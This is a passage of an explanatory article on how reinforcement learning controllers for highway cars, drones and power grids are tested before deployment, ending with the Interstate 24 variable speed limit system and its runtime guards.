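# Reinforcement learning in traffic control, drone navigation and power grids, and how to test it before deployment

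## Learned controllers and the basics of testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that score well. Engineers use it for tasks that need long sequences of decisions, where nobody can write down the right decision for every situation in advance. Controllers built this way now set speed limits on a stretch of Interstate 24 in the United States, fly drones, and propose actions to power grid operators.

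A bad decision by a learned controller in traffic control, drone navigation or a power grid can injure people or cause a blackout, so whoever installs one has to judge beforehand whether it has been tested enough. Engineers have had measures to inform that judgement for ordinary software for decades, but they have not agreed on any of the measures proposed for learned controllers.

### How a policy learns

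*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a car cruising on a highway. At each time step, a camera on the front of the car delivers an image, which is the observation. The controller responds with an action: turn left, turn right, go straight or do nothing. The environment, meaning everything outside the controller, then advances one step, and the controller receives a reward of +1 if the car is going faster than 60 mph and −1 if it is going slower. The run stops after ten seconds or at a collision. One complete run is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. Training produces the policy, which is the rule that turns observations into actions.

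The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of possible states, here the positions and speeds of the car and of every vehicle near it. $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Relying on a camera makes this assumption hard to meet, since one frame does not show how fast the truck ahead is moving, and two quite different traffic situations can produce the same image. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats such cases as partially observable processes, in which the controller must estimate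 the state from its observations so far.

Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is an average over starting states and over the randomness in the traffic (and in the policy, if it has any). The discount factor keeps the sum finite for tasks that never end. It also sets the horizon, which is roughly how far into the future rewards still matter in training. By Murphy's rule of thumb, a factor of $1 - 1/T$ gives a horizon of about $T$ steps, so a controller that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ has a horizon of about two seconds. For that controller, a penalty ten seconds away has about 0.6 percent of the weight of the same penalty now.

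Training the highway car on its reward can favour a crash over safe braking. Suppose the car has a brake as a fifth action, acts once a second, and uses $\gamma = 0.9$. A slower truck is ahead. One policy brakes, spends the fifth to seventh seconds below 60 mph, and finishes the ten seconds unharmed, for a discounted reward of 2.96. Another holds its speed and hits the truck at the end of the sixth second, for a discounted reward of 4.69. A designer would add a penalty for collisions. A penalty of 3 points is just enough to make braking score higher here, but it is too small if avoiding the truck takes four seconds of braking instead of three.

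Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish a functional fault, an episode containing a state that breaks a stated requirement, from a reward fault, an episode whose total reward falls below a threshold. A car that crashes at high speed can have a functional fault despite a high total reward, while a car that drives at 25 mph for the whole episode has only a reward fault.

A policy for a problem with only a few states could be a table. For camera images, designers use a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in an image and outputs one number per action, and the car takes the action with the highest number. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many episodes so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Nobody enters a rule such as "brake when the gap is short". Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point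 out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the method scores actions but does not label them right or wrong. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) note in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained for the same task typically behave differently, because the initial weights and the states met in training vary by chance. A good test result for one policy is therefore weak evidence about its retrained successor.

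An untrained policy crashes constantly, so most training happens in simulators, where crashes do no damage and thousands of episodes can run in parallel. Most testing happens there too. Recordings from real roads are a poor substitute because logs of unsafe states are hard to obtain, as Zolfagharian and colleagues observe. However, a policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors about traffic. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a policy encounters in training and those it encounters in use.

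Part of that shift can come from the policy itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses that in closed-loop operation, where a policy's actions affect the world, the policy shapes the range of states it later encounters. A car that follows too closely will encounter more emergency braking than the average driver does. Small errors can also add up over a long episode, even if each action looks reasonable.

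### How much authority a policy has

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, cause serious damage, or shut down an essential service. The term describes the whole system. How much of the danger comes from the policy depends on what safeguards, if any, can block or change its output before it takes effect.

A policy may control a system alone. In the highway car, the network's output would then go straight to the steering and brakes, and the car would carry out any mistaken command.

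A learned policy may act behind a runtime guard, which is conventional code that checks each action during operation and can block or change it. A guard could measure the gap to the vehicle in front and brake whenever the gap falls below two seconds, whatever the network's output. Marzari and colleagues describe guards that rest on certificates from control theory, which are mathematical functions that mark out a set of safe states. These guards give strong guarantees when engineers can derive the certificate from known physics. When engineers have to learn the certificate from data, they also need to verify it. Shielding, one type of guard, has so far worked mainly in small problems with discrete states. A guard also protects only against the hazards it checks for. The two-second rule does nothing about a car alongside, so tests should cover the policy and guard together.

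In the remaining arrangement, a person makes the decision. The network displays a suggestion such as "change lane", and the driver follows it or doesn't. This may well be safer, because the policy's errors do harm only if somebody accepts them, but the result also depends on how much time and information the person has. Running the policy alone in a simulator measures the quality of its suggestions, not the quality of the resulting decisions.

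### Testing an ordinary program

Most of the vocabulary of testing comes from ordinary code, and ten lines are enough to show it. This program picks the number for a highway sign from the measured speed of the traffic and the weather:

```
def sign_speed(traffic_mph, raining):
    limit = 70
    if traffic_mph < 40:
        limit = 50
    if raining:
        limit = limit - 10
    if limit < 45:
        limit = 45
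    sign = str(limit) + " mph"
    return sign
```

A test case is an input on which to run the program, such as traffic moving at 30 mph in rain. The test oracle is the rule or source used to decide whether the program's output, here a speed limit of 45 mph, is correct. In this example, the oracle could be the highway authority's written rules, which set the limit at 70 mph in free-flowing traffic and 50 mph once traffic drops below 40 mph, with 10 mph subtracted in rain and a minimum of 45 mph. Under these rules, the program's output is correct. Many programs have no such document. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a human then has to judge the output, which holds back the automation of the rest of the testing.

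Coverage is the share of a defined set of items that the tests exercise. The single test above runs all ten lines, so statement coverage is 100 percent. But it makes every `if` condition true, so branch coverage, which counts the outcomes of decisions, is three out of six. A second test with traffic at 60 mph in dry weather covers the other three outcomes.

Suppose somebody mistyped the sixth line, so that rain takes off 20 instead of 10. Both tests still pass, because the floor of 45 gives the same result in the first and it isn't raining in the second. It takes a third test, at 60 mph in rain, to expose the error.

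Mutation testing introduces mistakes of this kind on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change (the mutants), and runs the tests on all of them. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests detect. This takes far more computing than measuring coverage does. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating tests automatically, justifies the extra computing on the grounds that coverage shows that code ran, but not that anyone checked the result in a meaningful way. According to the studies that *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites, mutation-based measures also track fault detection more closely than statement or branch coverage does.

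A test adequacy criterion is a stated rule for when a set of tests is sufficient. Pezzè and Young (2007) define it as a set of obligations, which a test suite satisfies when all its tests pass and each obligation is met by at least one test. "Run every branch" is such a criterion, and "detect 90 percent of the mutants" could be another. Measuring the quality of tests had already been a major research topic for two decades when Zhu, Hall and May surveyed the field in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997).

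A program can satisfy a criterion and still be incorrect, as the mistyped line shows. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* recommends using unmet obligations mainly as hints about which tests to add. Customers and regulators can also write coverage requirements into contracts and rules, because two engineers who measure the branch coverage of the same tests on the same program get the same number.

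### Testing a policy

A test case for a policy needs to cover more than one input image and one output action, because whether "turn left" is right depends on what happens over the next several seconds. Lin and colleagues therefore define a test case as the initial configuration of the environment, and they change nothing after the policy's first action so that the scenario stays realistic. Other researchers alter the observations partway through to see how easily a policy makes mistakes. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that this tends to produce unrealistic situations, and that it tests robustness to interference more than ordinary competence.

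Betten and colleagues formally define a test case as a pair $x = (s_0, \text{key})$, where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\text{key}$ is a number that fixes all the simulator's random choices so that anyone can replay the test. Running policy $\pi$ on $x$ produces a whole trajectory, $\text{exec}(x, \pi) = \tau$. Their oracle is a function of that trajectory that returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

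For the highway car, $s_0$ might put the car in the middle lane at 62 mph with a truck 100 feet ahead going 50 mph, and the key would determine whether the driver in the next lane speeds up. The oracle returns 1 if any state in the trajectory is a collision. From some starting states, such as one with the truck three feet ahead, every policy crashes, so the tester learns nothing about the one being tested. Betten and colleagues therefore keep only test cases that at least one policy has passed.

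The policy keeps changing during training, so failures seen along the way are not a ready-made test suite either. *DreamTest* (2026), which presents a method for finding failures, lists reliance on these outdated records as a flaw in earlier evaluations and re-runs each configuration on the final policy.

With traffic speeds in whole numbers from 0 to 100, the sign program has 202 possible inputs, and a tester could try them all. If five vehicles around the car can each take 100 positions and 20 speeds, there are about $3 \times 10^{16}$ starting states, even before accounting for randomness. A simulator that ran a million episodes a second would need about a thousand years to cover them. A tester also cannot run only the hardest cases and infer the rest. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a policy succeeded at a difficult task and failed at an easier one.

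So testers have to sample, and someone has to decide when the sample is large and varied enough. The testing gap is that policies enter service without an agreed measure of sufficient testing. Branch coverage cannot close this gap, because a policy's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights rather than on branches in code. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) describes how to determine test adequacy for policies as an open question. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025 and found that adequacy measures have limited scalability and efficiency, that oracles remain underdeveloped, and that validation in real applications is missing. Agents built on large language models are a different technology, but their developers face much the same problem. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*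 (2026) finds that they have no widely accepted adequacy standard and that each project makes its own judgement.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a deployment-readiness score for safety-critical policies, with seven pass-or-fail gates. They include a violation rate of at most 1 percent, human or automatic intervention at most 10 percent of the time, and a computing time of at most a quarter of the interval between actions. The checklist is sensible, but the thresholds are one book's choice. If a violation meant a collision and an episode lasted ten seconds, a car on a highway could pass the violation gate while crashing about once every 17 minutes. None of the gates takes account of the number of episodes tested, so a policy with no violations in ten episodes passes the violation gate as easily as one with none in a million.

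## Why ordinary software tests say little about a learned policy

One controller written in two ways makes the difference between testing code and testing a learned policy concrete. Suppose a highway authority wants an electronic sign to set the speed limit from five measurements: traffic speed at the sign, traffic density in vehicles per mile of lane, traffic speed a mile ahead, rainfall in inches per hour, and visibility in feet. The sign can display 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. An engineer could write the controller as if-then rules:

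```
def rule_sign(speed, density, ahead, rain, sight):
    if ahead < 25:
        return 30
    if ahead < 40 or density > 60:
        return 40
    if speed < 50:
        return 50
    if rain > 0.3 or sight < 500:
        return 60
    return 70
```

Or the engineer could train a small neural network in a traffic simulator, with a reward for short journeys and a penalty for crashes. The code that runs the network is even shorter:

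```
def network_sign(x):
    h1 = maximum(0, W1 @ x + b1)
    h2 = maximum(0, W2 @ h1 + b2)
    scores = W3 @ h2 + b3
    return [30, 40, 50, 60, 70][argmax(scores)]
```

`x` holds the five measurements, scaled to between 0 and 1. The lines for `h1` and `h2` multiply their input by a grid of weights, add further weights, and replace negative results with zero. The next line computes one score per speed limit, and the last picks the limit with the highest score. With 64 units in each of the two middle layers, the network has 4,869 weights.

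Five tests run every line of the rules and cover all eight outcomes of the four `if` statements. The first test is a clear afternoon with traffic at 60 mph both at the sign and ahead, 20 vehicles per mile, no rain, and 2,000 feet of visibility. The rules return 70. Each of the other tests changes one of these conditions. The rules return 30 if the traffic ahead slows to 20 mph, 40 if it slows to 35 mph, 50 if the traffic at the sign slows to 45 mph, and 60 if half an inch of rain falls per hour.

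The clear afternoon input alone is enough to run every line of the network's code. The function `maximum` makes a comparison for each unit, and one input normally covers both outcomes because it makes some of the 128 sums positive and others negative. Coverage would still be complete if all 4,869 weights were replaced with random numbers. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage of a neural network.

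### What conventional assurance relies on

Aviation has some of the most demanding rules for software. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes DO-178C as the primary document that American, European and Canadian authorities use to approve software on commercial aircraft. The standard grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and requires more evidence at the higher levels. It does not apply to road signs, but much safety-critical software uses the same methods.

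One of them is traceability. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. For example, the sign might be required to show at most 40 mph when density exceeds 60 vehicles per mile. An auditor can point to the condition that implements that requirement and the test that checks it.

Developers then use structural coverage to check the tests. They derive tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that no test reached. Such code means that either a test is missing or the program does something the requirements don't call for. The most critical software must meet a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The five tests above don't meet it. All five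 would still pass if an engineer deleted `or density > 60`, because none has dense traffic. MC/DC requires two more tests, one that changes only the density of the clear afternoon and one that changes only its visibility.

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain why aviation came to rely on these measures. Their tutorial covers DO-178B, which preceded DO-178C and required MC/DC only for level A. In their view, statistical quality control works for physical devices but not for software, and any conclusion about a program's quality is risky unless testers have tried every possible input. Structural coverage is a partial substitute for trying every input.

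Testers also group inputs into classes that the program treats alike. Whenever traffic ahead is slower than 25 mph, the rules return 30 through the same code path. A test at 20 mph therefore represents the whole class, and tests at 24 and 25 mph check its boundary.

All three methods rely on the program's behaviour being visible in its code, but a network's behaviour is determined by its weights. No single weight in `W2` corresponds to a requirement, because each one affects the response to almost every traffic situation. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot meet the traceability objectives. The structural coverage objectives are achievable, but meeting them reveals little about the model's behaviour.

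Grouping inputs fails for a related reason. The network divides traffic situations into five groups, one per speed limit, but nobody wrote down the borders. Its first layer can divide the space of five measurements into up to 8.3 million regions with different formulas, and the second layer can divide these further. The scores change continuously, so two nearly identical situations will usually get the same limit, but the code doesn't show how similar they must be.

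In the same analysis, Dmitriev and colleagues find that a network with frozen weights can meet every objective that the existing standard sets for level D, the second-lowest level, because the objectives that cause difficulty do not apply there. The finding helps with low-stakes uses, but not with a policy whose errors could kill.

### From single decisions to whole episodes

Dividing each of the sign's five measurements into 20 bins gives $20^5$, or 3.2 million, cells. That is too many for a person to review, but an ordinary computer can run the network once in every cell within seconds. If the sign made one isolated decision, these runs would test much of its behavior.

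Each decision the sign makes changes the traffic it measures next. Suppose it makes a decision every 30 seconds, and each measurement can stay in its bin or move to a neighbouring one between decisions. Then there are about $7 \times 10^{15}$ possible sequences of five decisions, which cover two minutes of traffic.

The rules have a fault that appears only over a sequence of decisions. A minor incident slows traffic at the sign to 45 mph, and the limit drops to 50. After the incident clears, drivers obey the sign and travel at 48 mph. Since 48 is below 50, the sign keeps showing 50, possibly all night. All seven tests pass because each response is correct by the rules. An engineer who suspects the problem can find the line of code that causes it and change it. The network could have the same fault without any such line, and only long simulated runs would reveal it.

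Chance multiplies the work again. The same limit in the same traffic may be followed by smooth flow or by a pile-up, depending on what the drivers do. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of repetitions needed to observe, with confidence $c$, an outcome that has probability $p$:

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

At 90 percent confidence, $n$ is 22 for an outcome with a probability of 10 percent and 2,302 for one with a probability of one in a thousand. These figures are for one action in one state. Trying all five limits 22 times in each of the sign's cells would take 352 million runs.

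All of these tests run in a simulator, so distribution shift limits what they can show. If the simulator never combined heavy rain with an empty road, the network's response to that combination is a by-product of training on other situations. Anyone reading the rules can see that they return 60 in that case. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for analysing the hazards of learned policies, lists critical failures in regions that training never explored among the main reasons standard evaluation falls short.

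The effects of retraining are also hard to confine. If the authority changes `return 60` to `return 55`, the change affects only the situations that reach that line, and testers can concentrate on those. Retraining the network to handle rain better can alter all 4,869 weights and unintentionally change how it responds to traffic in dry weather, so testers have to rerun the whole test suite.

### Deciding whether a test has failed

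Even a tester with unlimited computing power would need to know which behaviour is correct, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. The requirements define correct behaviour for the rules, but checking the network the same way would take a list of correct limits for 3.2 million cells. The authority probably has no such list, or it could have installed it as the controller.

The reward is an unreliable test of a policy, even though it already gives every episode a score. The highway car in the previous section earned more by hitting the truck than by braking, so a test that relied on its reward would pass the crash.

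Counting crashes avoids this, but no policy could prevent some crashes, such as the one that starts with a truck three feet ahead. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, therefore define a bug by comparison with the best possible policy. Let $P_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from state $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest probability that any policy could achieve from there. The state is a bug in $\pi$ if $P_\pi(s) > P^*(s)$. When they searched for better actions in LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, they found that at least half of the failures in their test states were unavoidable, though a raw failure count would have attributed them all to the policy.

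The definition is sound but hard to apply, because $P^*$ is usually unknown. Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as finding an optimal plan (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*), and anyone who could routinely find optimal plans might not need the learned policy.

The mistake may also come long before the crash. A car going 70 mph, 100 feet behind a stopped truck that blocks the whole road, can no longer stop in time. Tappler and colleagues call a state bad if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state. If the policy takes such an action and ends up in a bad state, nothing it does afterward can prevent the crash.

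The method looks for these boundary states with a search that backtracks whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The tester then starts the policy at or near the boundary states. Ordinary boundary testing tries values on both sides of an edge, but this method uses only the side from which the policy can still escape, since any policy would fail from the other side.

### Comparing one policy with another

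In differential testing, testers run two programs on the same input and compare the results, so they don't need to know the correct answer beforehand. If another policy succeeds from a state where the tested policy fails, the failure was avoidable.

Training produces many intermediate policies, which testers can compare with the final policy without training new ones. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) compared a policy with 20 others from its own training on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks. In the blocks puzzle, the comparison flagged 35 percent of the test states that the policy could not solve. The best earlier method flagged 48 percent, and the two combined flagged 75 percent. In another puzzle, Childsnack, the combination flagged only 3 percent. The unflagged states might be unsolvable, or every available method might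 have missed the solution.

Comparing policies also helps with delayed harm. If another policy has a better way to the goal from a late state in a run, the tested policy was also doing worse than it could have from every earlier state in that run, so the tester can work backwards and mark all of those states as bugs. A flagged starting state therefore doesn't show where the policy made the mistake.

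In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a policy's test records to build a stronger challenger to compare it with. They call the comparison self-referential because the challenger learns only from the tested policy's behaviour. Their method, DELTA, first searches for failures by fuzzing, which means generating many test inputs by altering earlier ones, and records every run, good or bad. It then trains the challenger on those records without running the simulator. Finally, it runs both policies from the same starting states and reports an "optimality issue" wherever the challenger earns more reward. The search favours starting states that lead to unfamiliar situations, that resemble earlier wins for the challenger, or from which the two policies take different routes.

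He and colleagues tried this on five standard simulated tasks, with two hours for each search and five repetitions. The tested policies had succeeded in 93 to 99 of 100 ordinary runs beforehand, but fuzzing found between 77 and 1,184 failures per task. The best type of challenger exposed an average of 2,518 optimality issues per task, 50.2 percent more than the best of three existing search methods found with the same challenger. On Acrobot, the challenger had a slightly lower average reward than the tested policy but still beat it from 5,450 starting states.

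The issue counts somewhat overstate the problems found, because any difference in reward qualifies, however small, and neighbouring starting states count separately. The 3,752 issues on MountainCar fell into about 58 cells of a grid over the starting states, and into three or four patterns of behaviour. When the researchers added random wind to the Hopper task and required a statistically significant difference over five runs, the count was 88, against 1,739 without wind, although the repetitions also left time for fewer starting states. Because DELTA uses the reward as its oracle, it can also find a policy that is better at the wrong objective.

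The most useful result for deployment comes from the next step, in which they retrained each policy on the runs where the challenger had done better, re-ran the scenarios that had caused failures, and then started a new search.

| Task | Failures before retraining | Failures in the same scenarios afterwards | Failures in a fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
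| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot (swing up a pendulum) | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper (hop on one leg) | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D (walk on two legs) | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

Retraining helped on every task, but by less than the old tests suggested. On Walker2D, failures fell by 98 percent in the old tests but by 58 percent in the fresh search. On MountainCar, the old tests would have suggested that no problems were left. The experiment does not separate failures the first search missed from failures retraining introduced, but in either case, passing the old tests was poor evidence that the new policy was safe.

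He and colleagues also argue that a challenger's failure to win confirms that the tested policy is near-optimal. This seems too strong, because the challenger learns from the tested policy's runs, so both may be weak in situations those runs never reached. They acknowledge this risk elsewhere in the paper and treat their counts as a lower bound.

### Making a solved task easier

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes a program's input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For the speed sign, worse visibility should never raise the limit if the other four measurements stay the same. A computer can check this across all the cells with about three million comparisons between neighbouring visibility bins, and nobody has to know the right limit for any cell.

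Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) stress in *Gimitest*, a paper on a tool for testing policies, that such relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a sign stuck at 70 mph would pass all the visibility comparisons.

Eniser and colleagues apply the idea to whole episodes. In their highway task, a car has to get through two lanes of traffic without a collision. Removing a vehicle ahead makes the task easier, because any driving that avoided a collision before would still avoid one. A policy that succeeds in the heavier traffic should therefore also succeed in the lighter traffic. In general, if state $t$ is an easier version of state $s$, then $P^*(t) \le P^*(s)$. If the policy nonetheless fails more often from $t$, then

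$$P_\pi(t) > P_\pi(s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

and some other policy must do better from $t$. The tester has found an avoidable failure without ever computing $P^*$.

The highway task was small enough for the researchers to check their method against an exact oracle, which found an average of 589 bugs per run. The metamorphic oracle found 553 of them. The metamorphic oracle worked best with small changes, since a policy rarely fails after a task has become much easier.

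Part of this success comes from the simplicity of the task. The other vehicles hold a constant speed and never change lanes, so removing one has no effect on the rest. On a real road, another driver might accelerate into the gap. Similarly, people drive faster in dry weather, so it is not necessarily an easier case than rain for the speed sign. A tester who gets such a relation wrong will report bugs that do not exist.

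General-purpose relations avoid some of this work. *MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine that should hold for any deterministic policy in an environment that responds smoothly to small changes. On three simulated tasks, the relations detected on average 84 percent of the policies that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. However, each relation needs a threshold for how far two runs may differ, and the method sets these thresholds by assuming that the current policy is correct. It can therefore show that a later version has got worse, but not whether the first version was fit to install.

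Relations can also reveal faults in how a policy reaches its goal. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) applies five relations to robots and finds that they complement pass-or-fail checks of task completion by assessing how the robot moved.

### Ordinary controllers face large state spaces too

A sceptic could reply that these problems are not specific to learning. Conventional autopilots and cruise controls also run in closed loop, in a random world, with far more possible states than anyone can test, and engineers still install them.

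They can do so partly because they know the form of the controller. Take a cruise control that corrects a fixed fraction $k$ of the speed error at each step. If the car responds as its model predicts, the error $e$ follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t \quad\text{so}\quad |e_t| = |1-k|^t\,|e_0|$$

For any $k$ between 0 and 2, the error shrinks at every step from every starting speed. With $k = 0.2$, an error of 10 mph falls below 1 mph after 11 steps. Two lines of algebra cover infinitely many states, so testing can focus on whether the real car matches the model, for example on a steep hill or with a slow throttle. Real controllers need more complex mathematics, but control theory provides the same kind of argument for many of them.

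In conventional designs, engineers also divide the control task into modules such as perception, path planning and motor control, and verify each against its own objectives, as Senczyszyn and colleagues describe. A policy that goes directly from observations to actions has no such modules to verify separately. Formal verification can recover some guarantees, but mainly for small networks and simple properties.

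Written programs are not always easier to analyse than learned policies. A program with thousands of hand-tuned settings may be as hard to analyse as a network, and a learned policy with a few dozen states could be a table that an engineer reads in full. Control theory also helps less with the speed sign than with cruise control, because drivers do not follow a simple equation. Written rules for the sign would need simulation and a careful trial on the road as well. But the authority could read the rules' response to any situation beforehand, and correct one response without disturbing the others.

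## Speed limits set by reinforcement learning on Interstate 24

On March 8, 2024, Tennessee began using a neural network to set variable speed limits on Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville. Researchers at Vanderbilt University trained the network's policy, which replaced the rule-based algorithm used since the variable limits went live on June 20, 2023. This stretch of highway carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day, and the morning rush hour brings stop-and-go waves in which a car's speed can swing by more than 50 mph. To warn drivers before they reach slow traffic, the state built 67 gantries, frames over the road that carry electronic signs. They stand about half a mile apart along 17 miles, with 34 for westbound traffic towards Nashville and 33 for eastbound traffic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the project as the first field deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning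 for variable speed limits. "Multi-agent" means several controllers, here one per sign, act in the same environment and affect one another.

An earlier trial on Interstate 24, in November 2022, put 100 cars with learned cruise control into traffic. Cruise control sets a car's speed directly, whereas a speed limit sign changes the traffic only if drivers respond to it. This dependence on drivers limits the harm one wrong output can do, but it also makes the sign system harder to test.

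### What the policy observes and what it earns

Every 30 seconds, the system chooses a limit for each sign. It starts with the sign furthest downstream, meaning furthest along in the direction of travel, and works back against the traffic. All the signs use the same network with the same weights. For each sign, the network receives five numbers:

- the traffic speed at the radar sensor assigned to the sign
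- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
- the speed at the next sign's sensor upstream
- the occupancy at that upstream sensor
- the limit that the system has just chosen for the next sign downstream

The policy sets the speed limit at 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Unlike the invented sign in the previous section, it gets no measurement of rain or visibility, so it can react to bad weather only after traffic has slowed down.

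Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, set out the reward, which is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{adapt}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{safe}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{mob}}$$

The adaptability term is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30, and zero otherwise. The safety term compares the sign with the next one downstream. It rewards orderly steps down towards a jam and penalises a limit more than 10 mph above the next one, by 2 points for every 10 mph of difference. The mobility term depends on the measured speed $v$ and rises from 0 in standing traffic to 1 at 70 mph:

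$$r_{\text{mob}} = \frac{e^{v/70} - 1}{e - 1}$$

Suppose traffic is moving at 30 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. A sign that shows 60 loses 2 points for adaptability and 1.8 for safety and gains 0.16 for mobility, for a total of about −3.6. A sign that shows 30 also gains 0.16 for mobility and loses no points.

None of the three terms in the reward measures crashes. The designers used gradual changes in the speed limit from one sign to the next as a stand-in for safety, on the theory that drivers who slow down gradually are less likely to hit the car in front. The theory is plausible, but a policy can score well on this reward without anyone having measured its effect on crashes.

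The team trained eight signs together in a commercial traffic simulator, on a seven-mile model of the westbound road upstream of a busy on-ramp. In each two-hour episode, heavy traffic created a jam in the first hour, and half as much traffic in the second hour let it clear. Only 5 percent of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, because the team expected low compliance around Nashville. The effective figure is higher, since a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind. One training run took 12.5 hours on a desktop computer. Speed limits were chosen once a minute in training, but are chosen every 30 seconds on the road.

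### Four guards between the network and the sign

The deployed system enforces its constraints at runtime, separately from the policy, because the team had already found in *MARVEL* that penalizing large steps does not always prevent them. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes four mechanisms for enforcing these constraints.

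Invalid action masking removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. The US manual on road signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that warn of slowing traffic. If the next sign downstream shows 30 mph, the mask leaves only 30 and 40. A driver approaching a jam therefore passes signs showing 60, 50, 40 and 30 rather than 70, 50 and 30. The rule does not restrict increases after a jam. The mask works the same way whatever the network's weights are, so the network's choices obey the rule even if nobody has tested the network.

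The second guard is speed matching. The traffic management center, which runs the road, requires limits that stay close to the speed of traffic so that they make sense to drivers. This guard acts only when the policy chooses 30 or 70 mph. If the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 43 mph, the guard raises the limit to 50, the next multiple of 10 above the measured speed. If 10 mph above the limit on the next sign downstream is lower than that, the guard uses the lower number instead. If the policy chooses 70 on a crowded road where traffic is moving at 52 mph, the guard lowers the limit to 60.

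The third guard lowers any limit that exceeds the legal maximum. That maximum is 70 mph on most of the road and 65 or 55 on some segments, and operators can lower it during roadworks. Because this guard runs after the mask, it can widen a step between signs that the mask has already permitted. Suppose the policy chooses 70 mph for one sign and 60 for the next, where the maximum is 55. The mask permits the 10 mph step, but the third guard then lowers the 60 to 55, making the step 15 mph. The traffic center's software checks the limits again before posting them, so drivers may never see such a step. Still, each guard could pass its own tests while the three together break a rule.

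The last guard removes one-sign bounces, in which a sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours, such as 30, 60, 50 in the direction of travel. The two deployment papers give different formulas for correcting a bounce. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues replaced the middle limit with the minimum of its neighbours, which gives 30, 30, 50. The formula in the 2025 paper uses the maximum, which gives 30, 50, 50. When the limits are multiples of 10 and obey the mask, the minimum is always the upstream sign's limit and the maximum is always the downstream sign's limit.

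The discrepancy may be only a misprint, but the formula affects the speed limits drivers see. Based on the shares in the 2025 paper, this guard made the final change to roughly 200,000 limits in six months. Lab-Work's *MARL-Based VSL Controllers*, the public release of the code, describes the guard without stating its formula, but it includes a record of every sign's limit before and after each guard on the morning of April 22, 2024. Few deployed policies come with data that allow such a check, but here a reader can use the record to determine which formula the system applied that day.

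### The tests before launch

The first tests used a simulated 17-mile version of the westbound road, with 34 signs instead of the eight in training. The team ran three scenarios ten times each. The first had two bottlenecks and 5 percent compliance, and the other two had one bottleneck each, with 50 and 100 percent compliance. The team compared the policy with the rule-based algorithm then in use and with no variable limits.

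Speed variation between neighbouring sensors, which served as the measure of safety, fell by 58 to 63 percent compared with no control. The rules did equally well or slightly better. The learned policy's advantage was in the length of the queues:
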